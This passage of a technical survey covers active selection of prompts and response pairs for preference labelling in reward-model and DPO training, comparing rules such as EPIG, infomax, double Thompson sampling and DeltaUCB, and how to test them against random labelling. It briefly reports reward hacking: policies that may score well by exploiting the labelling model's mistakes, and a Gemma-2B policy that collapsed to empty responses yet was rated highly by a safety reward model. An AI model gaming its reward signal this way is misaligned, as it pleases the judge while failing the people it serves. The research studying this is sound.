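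A separate experiment supports using the model's own gradients. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different halves of a dataset, then trained each version on the same three sets of preferences. One of the three sets produced the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. A feature space that ignores the model being trained would have ranked the sets the same way for both. The theory behind the rule covers very wide, fully connected networks, and the paper acknowledges that one step has no proof for transformers, the type of network that language models use.

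### Covering the prompts people will use

Both the log-determinant rule and ActiveDPO spread labels over whatever directions the pool contains. If a tenth of the pool is nonsense, they will spend labels on nonsense. Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) avoids this by scoring a label only on what it would reveal about the comparisons that matter. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to MacKay's 1992 paper, and *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) develops it as an alternative to BALD. For a candidate $x$ with label $y$, the score is

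$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\!\left[\, I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)\,\right]$$

where $x_*$ is a comparison drawn at random from actual use, $y_*$ is the label it would receive, and $I$ is the information that one label provides about the other. In classification, choosing the highest score is equivalent to minimising the expected error on the comparisons in use, as long as the model's own probabilities are right.

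Suppose an ensemble has four equally plausible members. Two kinds of comparison divide them, one common in actual use and one rare.

| Kind of comparison | Four members' predictions | Share of use | BALD score | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 95% | 0.368 | 0.211 |
| Rare | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 5% | 0.368 | 0.011 |

BALD can't distinguish the two, because either label would rule out half the ensemble. A label on either kind provides 0.222 nats about the next label of the same kind and no information about the other kind, so weighting by use makes the everyday comparison worth 19 times as much. A nonsense prompt that no user sends would score zero unless its label helped to predict labels on real prompts.

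EPIG's average can neglect rare prompts on which mistakes are seriously harmful. If the 5% in the table were requests for medical advice, a developer might prefer to minimise the largest variance over $\mathcal{T}$, or to give those prompts half the weight when drawing $x_*$. The largest variance can be too sensitive to rare examples, since one garbled comparison in $\mathcal{T}$ can determine it. Reporting the 99th percentile alongside the maximum would show when that has happened.

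EPIG also scores candidates separately, so it can fill a batch with near-copies of the comparison most relevant to everyday use. With a linear head, the remedy is the same as for the log-determinant rule. If $u_1, \dots, u_M$ are the feature differences of $M$ comparisons from actual use, labelling a candidate with feature difference $d$ reduces their average variance by

$$\frac{w}{1 + w\,d^\top S d}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(u_m^\top S d\right)^2$$

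A rule can pick the candidate with the largest reduction, update $S$ and repeat.

Drawing the target comparisons is harder for a reward model than for a classifier, because a log of users' prompts doesn't include the responses to compare. Those come from the policy and change as it trains. In the two-direction example, using all 100 labels on the first direction would be best if responses never differed in the second. That might be true of the policy's early responses, until training against the reward model pushes them in the second direction. Developers therefore need to draw new target responses from the current policy before each batch, and even then the targets will lag behind what the policy produces next.

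## Choosing which responses to compare for each prompt

A language model can generate many responses to one prompt, so collecting a label means choosing a prompt and then two of its responses. Many systems draw prompts at random, or use every prompt once, and use the reward model's uncertainty only to choose the responses. A batch then has many near-identical prompts only if the source of prompts is repetitive. The labels can still overlap heavily, because the most uncertain pairs may differ in the same way on every prompt.

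### Different prompts, same contrast

If 1% of prompts are about tenancy law and prompts arrive at random, about 1% of the labels will go to tenancy law, however uncertain the reward model is about it. This keeps the topic from filling the batch, but the rule also can't assign extra labels to tenancy law when they would improve the reward model, or skip a prompt whose responses are all alike.

No similar limit applies to the choice of responses. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 pairs. If only one pair per prompt has a certain kind of contrast, such as a very long response against a very short one, that kind can still fill the whole batch, making it 120 times as common there as among the candidates. With 100 responses per prompt, this factor can reach 4,950, compared with about 290 for BALD's first batch from the Reddit pool.

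Suppose a reward model's linear head has two features, length and accuracy, each with a prior variance of 1. Each of 64 prompts has one pair of responses that differ only in length, by 2, and another pair that differ only in accuracy, by $\sqrt{3}$, so the reward gaps have variances of 4 and 3. If the predicted preference probabilities are near 0.5, a rule that picks the most uncertain pair for each prompt will pick the length pair for all 64.

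| Batch of 64 | Sum of separate scores | Information from the labels together | Remaining variance of the accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 length pairs | 22.2 nats | 2.1 nats | 1.00 |
| 32 length and 32 accuracy pairs | 20.0 nats | 3.4 nats | 0.04 |

All 64 prompts are different, but the reward model still learns nothing about accuracy. If the model updates after the batch, the variance of the length gap falls from 4 to 0.06 and the rule switches to accuracy, so the mistake wastes at most 64 labels. In a contract for 20,000 labels with six weekly deliveries, the same mistake could waste about 3,300.

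### Epistemic neural networks

Most work on choosing response pairs estimates uncertainty with what it calls an epistemic neural network. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for any network that takes an extra input $z$, the epistemic index, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The amount the output varies with $z$ measures epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble fits the definition, with $z$ as the number of the member that makes the prediction.

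The definition is built around joint predictions, which assign a probability to several labels at once:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, z)\right]$$

Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing for which a network assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the labels "rabbit" and "duck". If the drawing is ambiguous, the four combinations of two people's labels each have a probability of 0.25. If everyone uses the same label but the network hasn't learned which, there is a 0.5 probability that both people say "rabbit", a 0.5 probability that both say "duck", and no chance that their labels differ.

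The team proves that a network can predict single labels almost perfectly and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. Accurate joint predictions are enough for near-optimal decisions. They also introduce the epinet, a small network that reads the main network's features together with $z$ and adds its output to the main prediction. Part of the epinet is random and fixed, as in the paired networks that Asghari and colleagues use. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, an ordinary image classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, while using fewer parameters than two of those classifiers.

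BatchBALD requires joint predictions to measure overlap between comparisons. Teams that choose response pairs have mostly used the epistemic index more simply, to measure how much the predictions for one pair vary.

### Double Thompson sampling

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this approach at Google DeepMind. They drew prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data in batches of 32, generated 100 responses to each with Gemini Nano, a small language model, and used a rule to choose two of the 100. A simulator based on the larger Gemini Pro then labelled each pair. They trained the reward model, an ensemble of ten heads on frozen features, on the results before drawing the next batch. The simulated labels were noisy, with two labels on the same comparison agreeing 62% of the time on average, near the bottom of the range for people.

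The team compared four rules. Passive exploration picks two responses at random. Boltzmann exploration tends to pick responses with high estimated rewards and ignores uncertainty. Infomax picks the pair whose choice probability varies most across the ensemble. Double Thompson sampling draws one ensemble member at random and picks the response it scores highest, then draws more members until one scores a different response highest. If 30 draws all lead to the same response, the rule picks the second response at random.

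A small example shows how infomax and double Thompson sampling diverge. Four ensemble members score four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| D | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

Every member scores A and B above C and D. The choice probability between C and D has a variance of 0.205, against 0.053 for A and B, so infomax compares the two bad responses, C and D. Double Thompson sampling always compares A with B, because every member scores one of those two highest.

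To measure success, Dwaracherla and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 100 new responses, and the simulator estimated how often people would prefer that choice to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Over five seeds, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The team suggests that infomax collects information even when that information doesn't help find good responses, as with C and D. Double Thompson sampling did best overall and needed only about 3,000 labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000.

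The test somewhat favours double Thompson sampling, because choosing the best of 100 responses only requires telling the top ones apart, while reinforcement learning also depends on the scores of mediocre ones. The language model also stayed fixed, so the 100 candidates kept including poor responses that infomax could select.

### A tenfold saving in online training

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari and colleagues, comes from the same research group and trains the language model as well. The team took 200,000 unique prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, shuffled them once, and worked through them in batches of 64. Uncertainty does not affect which prompt comes next, and the paper lists prompt selection as future work.

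For each prompt, the current 9-billion-parameter Gemma model generates 16 responses, sampling each token from its five most likely options. The selection rule is infomax, applied to all 120 pairs with the ensemble of 100 heads. After the simulator has labelled all 64 pairs, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It updates the main reward model, including the language model layers beneath the head.
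2. It freezes those layers and updates the 100 ensemble heads.
3. It updates the policy, using the labelled pair and the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.
4. It generates responses to another 64 prompts and updates the policy on those too, using estimated rewards and no new labels.

The algorithm updates after each batch of 64 labels, which comes to about 310 rounds of updates over 20,000 labels. Updating this often limits the harm that overlap within a batch can do.

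The policy update contains a small change that turned out to matter a great deal. If the reward model gives response $Y$ a probability $p$ of beating $Y'$, the update raises or lowers the probability of $Y$ in proportion to

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that the team calls an affirmative nudge. Without it, the signals for the two responses in a pair always sum to zero. With it they sum to $2\epsilon$, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to repeat whatever it has just produced.

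The paper compares four versions of training:

| Version | Where the compared responses come from | When the models update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random pairs from the starting policy | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | Random pairs from the latest policy | Every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels |
| Online | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The most uncertain pair out of 16 from the current policy | Every 64 labels |

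The team scored each policy by how often the simulator preferred its responses to the starting policy's on 1,000 held-out prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed version matched the offline version trained on 200,000, a measured gain in label efficiency of more than ten times.

Only part of the tenfold gain comes from uncertainty. The offline version differs from the information-directed one in the source of its responses, the frequency of its updates and the nudge, as well as in how it picks pairs. The online version matches the information-directed one on the first three but picks pairs at random, so it is the fair comparison for testing uncertainty. The information-directed version did better, so the choice of pairs helped. It also has a more complex reward head, but the team found that this head didn't improve the other versions. The paper plots both curves but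 doesn't quantify the labels saved between them, so the tenfold figure can't be credited to active selection.

The team ran two ablations to measure how much the rest of the design contributes. When they trained the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model, it did at best somewhat better than offline training and much worse than the online version. When they removed the nudge, performance collapsed partway through training. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a weaker policy.

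Some of the benefit of choosing pairs may be achievable without an uncertainty estimate. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The least uncertain pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most uncertain is "positive" and "Neutral". Suppose 12 of the 16 responses said positive and four said neutral. Only 48 of the 120 possible pairs would disagree, so random selection would waste 60% of its labels on that prompt. A rule that avoided pairs with the same meaning would waste none. Comparing infomax with such a rule would show how much the 100 heads add.

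The thousandfold figure is a projection. The team fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

using separate values of $a$ and $b$ for the offline and information-directed versions. They extended both curves and concluded that a million labels with the new algorithm would match a billion offline. The offline curve has to stretch 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 labels behind it.

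Small errors in the fit grow quickly over that distance. The number of offline labels needed to match the new algorithm's win rate at $n$ labels grows as $n$ to the power of the ratio between the two values of $b$. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100% as labels accumulate. If offline training levelled off earlier, no number of offline labels would match the new algorithm, and the gain would be undefined.

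As in the ActiveDPO experiments, the model that supplied the labels also judged the results, so a policy could score well by exploiting that model's mistakes. The algorithm that learns the model's preferences fastest would probably find those mistakes first. The comparison between versions still shows which one learns complicated preferences from the fewest labels, but not how many human labels that version would save.

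### Choosing large gaps instead of uncertain ones

*ActiveUltraFeedback* found little benefit from choosing the most uncertain pair of responses, but a large benefit from a different rule. The team, mostly at ETH Zurich, took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and collected one response to each from 30 open language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. They used each prompt once, in batches of 64, and selected one of the 435 possible pairs for each prompt. An AI judge, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, scored both responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was labeled as preferred. In a separate check, the judge agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time.

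An ensemble of 20 heads guided the selection. It gives each response an average reward $\bar r$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the interval around the average extends $\beta\sigma$ on each side, with $\beta$ set to 1 or 2. For two responses with a gap in average reward $\Delta = \bar r_1 - \bar r_2$ and a combined margin $W = \beta(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)$, the highest and lowest plausible probabilities that the first wins are $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\Delta + W)$ and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\Delta - W)$. The paper's version of infomax picks the pair with the largest difference between these two probabilities.

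DeltaUCB, one of the two new rules, keeps only the upper probability. It picks the pair with the largest $\Delta + W$, the biggest gap in quality that is plausible under the ensemble. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS), the other new rule, adds randomness. It draws a reward for each response from within that response's interval and picks the response with the highest draw, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest.

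With the four responses from the earlier example and $\beta = 1$, the scores are:

| Pair | Average gap | Combined margin | Plausible win probabilities | Infomax score | DeltaUCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| C and D | 0 | 3 | 0.05 to 0.95 | **0.91** | 0.95 |
| A and C | 4 | 2 | 0.88 to 0.998 | 0.12 | **0.998** |

Infomax again compares the two bad responses. DeltaUCB and DRTS compare a good response with a bad one, although the reward model can already predict the winner. (Any disagreement about the prompt's shared offset makes these intervals wider and more alike, which leaves DeltaUCB to choose mainly by the average gap.)

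Choosing a comparison with a predictable winner goes against the Bayesian account. The argument for doing so comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), who proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a language model trained on preferences learns mainly from the difference in quality within each pair. In their simplest experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer those responses to ones with two headings raised it to 81.1. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and it barely changed when both responses had three headings.

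The same effect appeared, much more weakly, for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose by 0.4 points, and reversing the preference lowered it by 0.7. DPO can also overshoot. In the heading experiment, the model turned almost every word into a heading, because DPO trained it to produce more headings and nothing in the training limited the number to three.

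Label noise is another reason to prefer large gaps. At the start of DPO, the model treats both responses in every pair as equally good, so each label pushes it equally hard. The average push towards the better response is proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the labeller picks that response. This is 0.24 for a true reward gap of 0.5 and 0.91 for a gap of 3, so a label on the pair with the larger gap moves the model nearly four times as far in the right direction on average.

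Both accounts can be right because they concern different models. Comparing A with C adds almost nothing to the training of an ensemble that already predicts confidently that A is better, but it can help a great deal in training a model that doesn't yet. *ActiveUltraFeedback* selects pairs using an ensemble of heads on a Skywork reward model already trained on millions of preferences. It then uses those pairs to train an ordinary reward model, tested on RewardBench 2, and a language model, trained with DPO, both starting from Tulu 3. These new models need basic comparisons that the ensemble's uncertainty gives no reason to select.

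### What the 30-model experiment found

The table gives the results with UltraFeedback prompts. The last two columns show gains over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on four language model benchmarks. DeltaQwen follows the recipe of Geng and colleagues without any labels. It always uses the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the preferred one and that of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the rejected one.

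| Rule | Judge's average score for the winner and loser | RewardBench 2 gain | Language model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.5 and 3.6 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Infomax | 3.7 and 3.2 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 and 4.6 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| DRTS | 4.8 and 2.0 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 and 2.1 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 and 2.9 | 0.100 | 0.137 |

The team treats differences of at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and 0.008 on the language model average as real. By that standard, infomax was no better than random selection for the reward model and clearly worse for the language model. DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection for both. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the new rules did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

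Infomax repeated the same kind of contrast even though every prompt was new, often pairing one weak model's answer with another's. It picked responses from small, older models far more often than their share of the pool. The paper's explanation is that large models reliably score well, while small ones succeed on some prompts and fail on others, which keeps the ensemble uncertain about them.

DeltaQwen is an even clearer case because it repeats one contrast on every prompt. It produced the best language model in the table and by far the worst reward model. A policy can improve by moving away from the style of a weak model, but a reward model has to rank responses from many sources. It may learn little from 60,000 comparisons between the same two models beyond how to tell them apart. The paper also attributes the reward model's poor result to a lack of diversity.

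The gains for reward models are less certain than they appear in the table. When the team reran the two new rules with five random seeds, the average RewardBench 2 gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. The standard deviation for DRTS was 0.025, larger than the 0.02 threshold. These runs may have used different settings, since the team tuned the ensemble separately for reward models and language models.

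Tuning could also have inflated the original figures. The team tried 12 combinations of settings for each uncertainty-based rule and kept the one with the best RewardBench 2 score. Random selection had no settings to tune. If all 12 combinations were equally good and their scores varied as much as the DRTS seeds did, the best would score about 0.04 above the average by luck, enough to explain the whole difference between 0.277 and 0.312. For DeltaUCB, by the same calculation, luck would explain only about 0.02 of a 0.057 difference.

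Results with other prompts are also mixed. On the Tulu 3 prompts, random pairs gave a RewardBench 2 gain of 0.360, more than DRTS (0.348) and infomax (0.306) but less than DeltaUCB (0.383). Averaged over all four prompt collections, the gains were 0.283 for random pairs, 0.287 for infomax, 0.306 for DRTS and 0.319 for DeltaUCB. DeltaUCB probably has some advantage in training reward models, but it is smaller than in the headline comparison.

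The language model gains are much more consistent, at least with DPO. Over the five seeds, they averaged 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, more than twice the gain for random pairs. The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark contributes most of the gain, but without it the main results still show 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random pairs. With SimPO, another method of training on preferences, the advantage nearly disappears. Random pairs gained 0.166, DeltaUCB 0.175 and DRTS 0.181, with a standard deviation between seeds of 0.015. The argument for choosing pairs with large gaps therefore depends partly on how DPO learns.

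DRTS also depends on having large gaps to choose from. Restricting it to the 15 largest models reduced the language model gain from 0.112 to 0.017. Using only the five largest and five smallest models gave a gain of 0.090 and required generating a third as many responses as the full set.

### Letting uncertainty choose the prompt as well

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, use uncertainty to choose both the prompt and one of the responses. They score each response by the probability that it would beat a randomly chosen alternative, known as its Borda score, and calculate an upper and a lower bound on that score. For each prompt $x$, the rule computes

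$$\alpha(x) = \max_a \overline{f}(x, a) - \max_a \underline{f}(x, a)$$

where $\overline{f}$ and $\underline{f}$ are the bounds for response $a$. It selects the prompts with the highest $\alpha$, takes the response with the highest upper bound, and compares it with a random one.

The formula measures uncertainty about how good the best response is. Suppose a prompt has two responses, one with bounds of 0.6 and 0.7 and the other with bounds of 0.1 and 0.65. The second response is very uncertain, but $\alpha$ is only $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$, because the best score is between 0.6 and 0.7 whatever the second response scores. If both responses to another prompt have bounds of 0.4 and 0.8, $\alpha$ is 0.4, so the rule selects that prompt for labeling first. The rule therefore avoids infomax's tendency to select bad responses.

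For a simplified setting with smooth reward functions, Mehta and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall on its worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels. They also ran simulations comparing three methods, which chose both the prompt and the response actively, only the response actively, or both at random. Choosing both actively gave the lowest median and worst-case shortfalls over ten random reward functions. But each prompt and each response was a single number, so the prompts were far easier to explore than the requests people send to a chatbot.

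The version for language models estimates uncertainty with dropout and trains with DPO. It draws a large random batch of prompts, scores each one separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it can again select near-identical prompts. Drawing the batch at random limits this redundancy, as it did in Gleave and Irving's experiment. With GPT-4o-mini as the labeller, the method generally beat uniform sampling on several datasets with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, especially later in training. The team describes the results as somewhat noisy and could run only a few seeds. The tests also didn't include the version with random prompts and actively chosen responses, so they don't show whether the gain came from the choice of prompts or of responses.

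### Why the results conflict

The four studies agree that the choice of pair matters, and disagree about which pair to choose.

| Study | Prompts | Candidate responses | Result for the most uncertain pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Random | 100 from a fixed language model | Good early, later far behind double Thompson sampling |
| Asghari and colleagues | Each used once | 16 from the policy in training | Better than a random pair |
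| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Each used once | One from each of 30 models | About equal to random for reward models, worse for DPO |
| Mehta and colleagues | Highest uncertainty in a random draw | Several from the policy in training | Not tested |

The source of the responses probably explains much of the conflict. When all 16 candidates come from the current policy, they are similar in quality, and an uncertain pair usually contains two answers that the policy might give. As the policy improves, bad responses become rarer, so infomax selects fewer of them. With 30 models of very different ability, the most uncertain responses come from weak models, and labels on them provide little information about a stronger model's behaviour. Selecting by gap, however, requires responses that differ widely in quality. A single policy produces few large gaps, which may be why *Random Is Hard to Beat* found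 no consistent benefit from filtering pairs by reward margin in online DPO.

The studies also differ in whether the model that selects responses for labeling is later trained on those labels. Asghari and colleagues use the same model for both, so a label that resolves the ensemble's uncertainty directly improves the reward model that trains the policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a well-trained ensemble to select examples for new models. Running infomax with an ensemble built on the same Tulu 3 model that is later trained on the labels would test this explanation, and the released code makes that fairly easy.

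Double Thompson sampling's ranking changes with the test for a similar reason. It came first when the test was to pick the best of 100 responses, but did worse than random selection when the chosen pairs were used to train a new model. Comparing two excellent responses helps find the better one, but the small difference between them gives DPO little to learn from.

All four studies used AI systems or simulators as labellers, so they could collect labels after every small batch. None of their selection rules accounts for the contrasts already chosen for other prompts in the same batch. With a linear head, the greedy log-determinant rule could do this by picking one pair per prompt and updating the covariance after each pick. This would take little computation, since 64 prompts with 120 pairs each give only 7,680 candidates. In the length and accuracy example, the rule would switch to an accuracy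 pair on the second prompt, before anyone had labelled the first prompt's pair.

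## Testing whether selection beats random labelling

Selection rules have beaten random labelling in some experiments and lost to it in others, so developers need to test a rule on their own data before relying on it. They can first check the selected batch for redundancy, which requires no labels, and pay for a trial only if the batch passes.

### Auditing a batch before paying for labels

The audit compares the selected batch with about 100 random batches of the same size from the same pool, using three measures:

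- The share of distinct prompts is the number of different prompts divided by the number of comparisons. On the Reddit pool it was about 70% for BALD, against about 99% for a random batch.
- The typical nearest-neighbour distance is the median distance from each comparison's feature difference to the closest other one in the batch. The calculation should try both orders of the two responses and keep the smaller distance, so that near-copies with swapped responses still count as close.
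- The information ratio is the information from all the labels together divided by the sum of their separate scores. It is 1 when the labels don't overlap.

A batch that falls below all 100 random batches on any of these measures probably contains too many near-copies. The measures detect different problems. A batch can have 64 distinct prompts and still repeat one contrast, such as a long response against a short one, on all of them. Distances would reveal this repetition, but they can miss overlap that builds up over many comparisons when no two are very close. The information ratio accounts for both kinds of overlap.

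The five comparisons that illustrated D-optimal design earlier form only ten possible batches of three, so the random baseline can be exact:

| Batch | Sum of separate scores | Information together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores (1, 2 and 3) | 1.01 nats | 0.70 nats | 0.69 |
| Greedy log-determinant (1, 4 and 5) | 0.87 nats | 0.83 nats | 0.96 |
| Average of all ten batches | 0.92 nats | 0.78 nats | 0.85 |

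The batch with the highest scores provides the least information of the ten, so random selection could not have done worse. The ratio shows this before anyone labels a comparison.

A high ratio isn't enough on its own, because a useless batch can have a ratio close to 1. Comparisons that the reward model already predicts with confidence have tiny scores and hardly overlap. The selected batch should therefore also contain more information than a random batch. The ratio usually falls as batches grow, so only batches of the same size are comparable. For large batches, the log-determinant formula is safer than a small ensemble. An ensemble of $K$ models can measure at most $\ln K$ nats, which would keep the ratio low however varied the comparisons are.

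Unusually large distances can also be a sign of garbled text, which lies far from everything else. Reading 50 of the selected comparisons takes about an hour and would reveal the problem. Passing the audit means only that the batch isn't redundant in the features the developer measured. The developer still needs a trial to find out whether the batch's labels improve the reward model.

### Designing the trial

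The cheapest trial reuses preference data that people have already labelled, as Melo and colleagues did. If no existing dataset resembles the new project, the team has to buy some random labels for the trial. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) object that collecting enough random data to judge a selection rule defeats the purpose of using one. The objection is weaker for a large project, because the random labels can still go into the final training set and the team needs a separate random sample for testing anyway.

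Both arms of the trial should use the same pool, starting labels, batch size, training procedure and number of labels. The developer should choose the selection rule and its settings in advance. Lowell and colleagues tested three active learning rules on four text classification datasets, and at least one rule beat random selection in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size. But a developer has to pick one rule before seeing the results, and individual rules beat random selection in only 60.9% of cases. Early leads didn't reliably last, so the trial should cover the number of labels the developer plans to buy.

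The main result should be the number of labels each selection rule needs to reach the same test score. Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, reviewed 306 papers that tested active learning rules. Of these, 241 compared a rule with random selection and 169 compared scores at a final budget, but only 26 compared the labels needed for a given score. Scores at a final budget can hide a real reduction in the labels needed, because all rules' scores converge as the pool runs out.

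Kath and colleagues propose summarising the whole learning curve in one number. They fit the score after $x$ added labels with a curve such as

$$\hat p(x) = a\left(1 - e^{\,c - x/b}\right)$$

where $a$ is the score with the whole pool labelled and $c$ sets the starting score. Both are the same for every rule, so only $b$ differs. The speed-up factor is

$$S = \frac{b_{\text{selection}}}{b_{\text{random}}}$$

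If $b$ is 150 for a selection rule and 600 for random selection, $S$ is 0.25, so the rule needs a quarter as many labels. Lower is better, and an $S$ of 1.1 means the rule needs 10% more labels than random selection. BAL-PM's reported savings correspond to an $S$ of about 0.67 on Reddit posts and 0.32 on news articles. One of the uncertainty rules that Kath and colleagues tested on images had an $S$ above 1.

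The factor assumes that a rule saves the same proportion of labels at every score. Kath and colleagues found this roughly true on audio, image, text and tabular data, except where performance stayed low. They advise against using the factor if the curve often falls, or if training has closed less than about 20% to 30% of the gap between the starting score and the score reached using every label.

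Comparing selection rules for reward models takes many repeated runs, because accuracy rises slowly with more labels. By the earlier estimate, a rule that saves a third of the labels gains only about 0.6 percentage points at a fixed budget. If accuracy varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, a trial would need about 40 runs of each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, five would be enough. Starting each pair of runs from the same labels and seed removes some of the variation.

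Comparing a selection rule with random labelling requires more than one test set. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) distinguishes two tests. Held-out comparisons from the training source measure whether a reward model has learned that source's preferences, while comparisons from another source measure whether what it learned still applies when the prompts, response styles or labelling methods change. The second set must not be used for training or choosing settings. Without this second set, the evaluation may miss improvements in generalisation from a rule that selects unusual comparisons.

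The trial should also train a policy, because reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, compared selection rules on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. The reward model predicted 58.19% of held-out human choices with D-optimal design and 58.22% with random selection. But the policy's shortfall, measured against a reward model fitted to other human labels, was about half as large with D-optimal design (0.0025 against 0.0049). Du and colleagues calculated these policies by formula from a fixed set of responses, so a trial that trains a real language model would be stronger evidence.

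A judge other than the one that supplied the labels should assess the policy, along with some tests of general ability. *Random Is Hard to Beat* shows what can happen otherwise. When Gemma-2B was trained against a reward model designed for safety, its average response shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet that reward model rated the trained policy above the starting one more than 70% of the time.

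### A second random baseline

Another useful baseline is to choose comparisons at random, but to label one from every prompt before labelling a second from any. It needs no reward model and almost no compute.

On the Reddit pool, this would make little difference within one batch of 320, because a random batch already contains almost no repeated prompts. It would matter more as labels accumulate. After 10,000 random labels, about 7,400 of the 14,000 prompts would have at least one label, whereas the second baseline would have covered 10,000 prompts.

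If a selection rule beats ordinary random selection but only ties this baseline, its gain probably comes from avoiding repeated prompts, and the developer can drop the ensemble. If it beats both, either its uncertainty estimates or a finer measure of diversity is helping. The developer can find out which by removing the uncertainty term and running the rule again, as Melo and colleagues did with BAL-PM.

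The same limit can apply to every rule in the trial, as it does in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Du and colleagues set a stricter limit by grouping comparisons with related text and allowing at most one from each group. Selection by entropy still did worse than random selection, with a policy shortfall of 0.0134, nearly three times as large, and a lower accuracy of 57.10%. Near-copies of the same text therefore can't explain why it failed, although comparisons with different text may still have taught the reward model the same thing.

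### A negative result from online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports one of the broadest comparisons with random selection on preference data. The experiments used online DPO to train four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples from each. The judges included a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one designed for safety (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. Each result is an average over three seeds. The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's.

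Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of 27 combinations of data, judge and model, and active selection had the higher rate in the other 10. If the two methods were equally good and the combinations independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. But random selection had the higher average win rate in all six combinations judged by a GPT-5 model. The largest difference among those six was on harmlessness with Qwen3-1.7B, where the win rate was 85.1% for random selection and 66.4% for active selection.

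Active selection also took about 20 times as long. One cycle of selecting comparisons and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds on an H200 GPU, compared with 8.95 seconds with random selection.

Its clearest benefit was in preventing collapses, in which a policy gets worse at everything except pleasing the judge. The experiments measured general ability as average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. For Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness, the changes in percentage points were:

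| Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |

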